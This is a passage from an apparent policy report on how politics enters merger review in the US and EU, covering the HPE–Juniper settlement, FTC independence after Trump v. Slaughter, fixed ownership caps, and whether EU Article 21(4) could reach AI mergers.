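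The FTC has no public interest test, but it also attached a condition about political content to a merger that year. It allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic if Omnicom agreed not to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views, unless a client asked it to. The FTC justified the condition as a way to prevent collusion between advertising agencies.

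Concentration thresholds did not keep politics out of merger review either. In January 2025, soon after Trump took office, the Justice Department relied on the thresholds when it sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper, another maker of network equipment, for $14 billion. The department alleged that HPE and the market leader, Cisco, would together control more than 70% of US sales of wireless networks for large organisations. It settled in June, shortly before the trial, after HPE had hired lobbyists with ties to the administration.

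In July the department fired two of the division's senior deputies. One of them, Roger Alford, alleged in a speech the next month that lobbyists had influenced the settlement and that officials above the division had "perverted justice". The department rejected his account. Alford had reason to resent the officials who fired him, but he had helped lead the division while it handled the case. Gail Slater, the head of the division, left in February 2026 after months of reported conflict with more senior officials, and an acting head took over.

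When Netflix agreed in December 2025 to buy the film studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery, Trump said that Netflix's market share could be a problem and that he would be "involved in that decision".

The FTC has become easier for a president to direct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners without accusing them of misconduct. A 1935 Supreme Court decision had let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal except for reasons such as neglect of duty. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Court let her removal take effect while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and its ruling weakened the commission's independence. Commissioners who fear dismissal have a reason to ask what the president wants before they vote on a merger.

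These cases weaken the argument that leaving politics out of merger law keeps it out of merger review, but they also strengthen the argument against giving officials more discretion. In the HPE case, outsiders could compare the settlement with the market shares in the department's complaint. If the department had instead alleged that the deal threatened democracy, nobody could have checked whether the settlement removed the threat.

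Fixed limits and outside review can restrict that discretion. After the FCC raised the share of national households that one company's television stations could reach from 35% to 45%, Congress set it at 39%. Any broadcaster can check a fixed number, and officials can't change it to favor an ally. The European Board for Media Services gives outsiders a formal role, and in the United States a federal judge must decide whether a Justice Department merger settlement is in the public interest. But a fixed number can't account for a new capability, and outside review takes time that a developer could use to extend its lead.

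### Security and pluralism in EU merger law

The EU assigns competition and political aims to different authorities. Under its Merger Regulation, the European Commission decides whether a large merger would significantly impede effective competition. Article 21(4) lets national governments take measures to protect public security, media plurality or the stability of financial firms, even if the Commission has approved the deal.

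The Commission's 2026 draft merger guidelines would replace those from 2004 and 2008. In its 2025 consultation on the revision, the Commission asked how merger review should deal with public policy and security. The Commission uses guidelines to explain how it applies the merger regulation. They cannot amend it, so they could not make security or media pluralism a separate reason to block a merger. The Commission could still consider security where it affects competition, for example if a merger left buyers with one supplier of an essential part. The older guidelines apply until the Commission adopts a final version.

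Article 21(4) does not list political control over AI. A government that wanted to stop an AI merger for that reason would have to present its concern as a matter of public security or media plurality, or ask the Commission to recognise a new public interest. The Commission would have 25 working days to answer such a request.
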